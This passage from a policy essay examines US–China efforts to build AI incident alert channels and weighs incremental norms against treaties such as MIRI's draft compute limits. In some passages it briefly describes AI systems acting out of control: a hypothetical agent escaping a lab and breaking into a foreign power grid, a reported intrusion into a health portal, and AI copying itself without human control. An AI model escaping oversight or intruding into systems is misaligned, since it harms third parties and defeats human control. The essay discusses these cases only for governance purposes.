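Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He wanted to discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments also planned to compare methods of testing models. A week later, they had not publicly explained who would staff the planned incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert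 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not include the topics Bessent listed.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). But three days before they met, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

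The two sides described the results differently. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent went further the next day, describing an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account says Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

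If China confirms Bessent's version, the norm will have expanded from nuclear weapons in 2024 to major military operations in 2026. The word "major" could still exempt most individual strikes. In Geneva that week, American diplomats were arguing for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons. Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

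Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting this year. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported holding the AI session planned for November or announced that the alert channel was working.

### Why governments might start with incident alerts

An alert channel requires little of governments because they only have to send a message. Governments agreed quickly on the early-warning treaty after Chernobyl for the same reason.

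For an alert to be useful, someone at the company must first notice the incident and tell the government. An official must then decide whether it is serious enough to report abroad, and contact a foreign office that has staff on duty. The first step may be the slowest. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health portal happened in June 2026, but the company did not tell the Australian government until September. Incident reports under California's law go to a state office, and no federal law requires companies to tell the federal government.

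The governments also need to agree on what to report and how to respond. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might see American software inside their grid and have no way to tell whether anyone had sent it.

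A government would want to send a warning when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the harm from embarrassment. Suppose the break-in has a 5% chance of provoking retaliation that would do 100 units of harm to the United States, and a prompt warning would cut that chance to 1%. The warning reduces the expected harm from 5 units to 1, so it is worth sending if the embarrassment does less than 4 units of harm. If the agent never left the laboratory's own network, China would not notice, the warning would prevent nothing, and even slight embarrassment would be a reason to keep quiet.

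Governments therefore have a much stronger self-interest in sharing alerts about incidents that cross borders than about near misses inside a laboratory. But other developers could learn from near misses how control fails before anyone gets hurt. To share them, a government would have to trust its rival not to exploit the details or use them to justify new trade restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

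Channels between Washington and Beijing have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, who declined. DigiChina's *Forum*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

### From alerts to verification

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for building on such a channel. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 agreed to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres to exchange messages about nuclear risks. Three months later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which they used those centres to send notices about missiles and bases. Inspectors could then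 compare a government's declarations with what they found on site.

Alerts about AI could develop in a similar way if governments began to declare some activities in advance. Each might tell the other where it was training models above an agreed size. The other could check this against satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales, and later ask to send inspectors. Waiting could make these checks harder, because chip records would be most useful while China depended on American chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips they were allowed to buy because China was building its own supply.

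The Soviet precedent gives only limited grounds for optimism. The treaty came 24 years after the hotline, and the later agreements owed much to a new Soviet leader who wanted them. A working channel gave the two governments a place to send declarations, but it did not make them want to limit their weapons.

### The case for small agreements first

Supporters of small agreements can point out that governments are willing to make them now. Amodei's plan would start with a promise that almost nobody opposes and move to harder ones as governments learned to check compliance. The United States and China began with alerts, which he had placed last, but the reasoning is similar. Even if the two countries never agreed on anything else, a timely warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

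The ban on biological weapons is a difficult example for this approach. A 1972 convention already forbids its members to develop or produce them by any means, so a promise not to do so with AI would add little for those countries. The convention also shows that governments can agree on a small first step and never take the next. It has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

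Supporters could reply that a ban on biological weapons is unusually hard to verify, because a small laboratory can make them and much of its equipment has peaceful uses. Large AI models need huge data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. This makes a second step more feasible, though governments might still not want to take it.

### The case for a treaty now

Others think the danger may arrive before a gradual process produces any limits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the UN. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They did not specify the lines, but the organisers gave examples such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control.

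The best argument from the appeal's signatories is that some limits are already widely accepted, so governments could make them binding without waiting for agreement on everything else. The signatories also relied on earlier norms, since they wanted the red lines to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. They disagree with supporters of small steps mainly about speed and legal force.

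The end-2026 deadline is less than four weeks away and no such agreement is in sight. The UN Secretary-General set the same deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and governments are missing that one too. A deadline can focus attention, but it has little effect on a government that prefers no agreement. Of the critical states, the United States openly opposes global rules. China is more supportive in public but has not shown that it would accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

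Some campaigners want much stricter limits, such as the ban proposed in the superintelligence statement of October 2025. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, published a draft agreement for such a ban. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

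The MIRI draft would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of that period) in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so someone hiding a cluster just under the limit would need about five years to reach the banned scale.

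Finke objects that better methods would keep improving models under computing caps, and that objection also applies here. MIRI's answer is to restrict research that would make dangerous systems easier to build. But inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre, and many scientists would resist restrictions on what they may study.

The draft treaty would require governments to give up far more than earlier treaties did. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. The draft could still be useful if that changed suddenly, as the guidelines written before Chernobyl were after the accident. It also lets critics find its problems before anyone needs it.

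### Doubts about any global treaty

The Trump administration holds that existing law is enough and that heavier regulation would slow innovation and help rivals. A narrower argument accepts the risks but questions the need for a worldwide treaty. According to the UN panel's figures, laws in the United States and China alone could cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, without giving nearly 200 governments a say over every clause.

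National laws can also reach companies abroad. The EU already regulates the most capable models sold in its market, wherever their developers are based. And governments can prepare for attacks or accidents by improving cybersecurity and disease surveillance, whether or not their rivals cooperate.

The 90% figure is a better argument for an agreement between the United States and China than for no agreement. Each government would worry that strict rules at home would let the other overtake it, much as Anthropic worried about its competitors when it dropped its pledge to halt training. Separate national laws would not remove this worry unless each government could check that the other was enforcing its own. The 90% share could also shrink as other countries build data centres, so the agreement would eventually need a way for them to join.

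Delangue's concern about concentration is harder to answer. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for companies with a lot of money. Strict rules could therefore entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives are asking for such rules. A treaty could exempt smaller models, but it would still give a few governments and companies great influence over the largest ones.

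### How much could change during a negotiation?

The main objection to gradual norm-building is that AI may change too fast for it. The table shows how much the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow in the time earlier agreements took. It uses METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months and the slowest cited by the UN's panel, seven months.

| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
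|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the early-warning treaty | 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Ottawa invitation to the landmine treaty | 14 months | 15 times | 4 times |
| Space declaration to treaty | 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| Call to end mine exports to the landmine treaty | 4 years | 10,000 times | 120 times |
| Voluntary chemicals procedure to treaty | 9 years | 1 billion times | 44,000 times |
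| Ozone plan to the Montreal Protocol | 10½ years | 34 billion times | 260,000 times |

Public models can now complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. At the faster rate, they would reach about 400 hours (ten weeks of full-time work) in 14 months and about 27,600 hours (nearly 14 working years) in three years. The largest numbers in the table are not forecasts, because shortages of chips, electricity or suitable training data could slow progress long before models reached them, and nobody could test a model on a task a billion times longer than today's. Task length is also not a direct measure of danger.

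On these figures, negotiators on a nine-year timetable could not rely on present descriptions of what AI can do, even at the slower rate. If the Bletchley declaration of November 2023 is the starting point, a treaty as quick as the one on outer space would arrive around the end of 2026, and one as slow as the chemicals treaty in late 2032.

Starting with a treaty might not save time. Governments took about five years to go from first studying a Council of Europe convention on AI to having a text they could sign, and the convention is still not in force. An ambitious treaty on superintelligence could take longer, because governments would have much more to lose. Negotiators of the landmine treaty moved quickly by leaving out governments that disagreed, but a treaty on advanced AI would need both the United States and China.

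A duty to report an escaped AI agent, a staffed office to receive the report and a right to ask questions would remain useful as models improved, but a fixed threshold for computing power could be obsolete before enough states had ratified the treaty. Governments could instead put the duties in the treaty and let a technical committee revise the thresholds, but under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a single member could block every revision.
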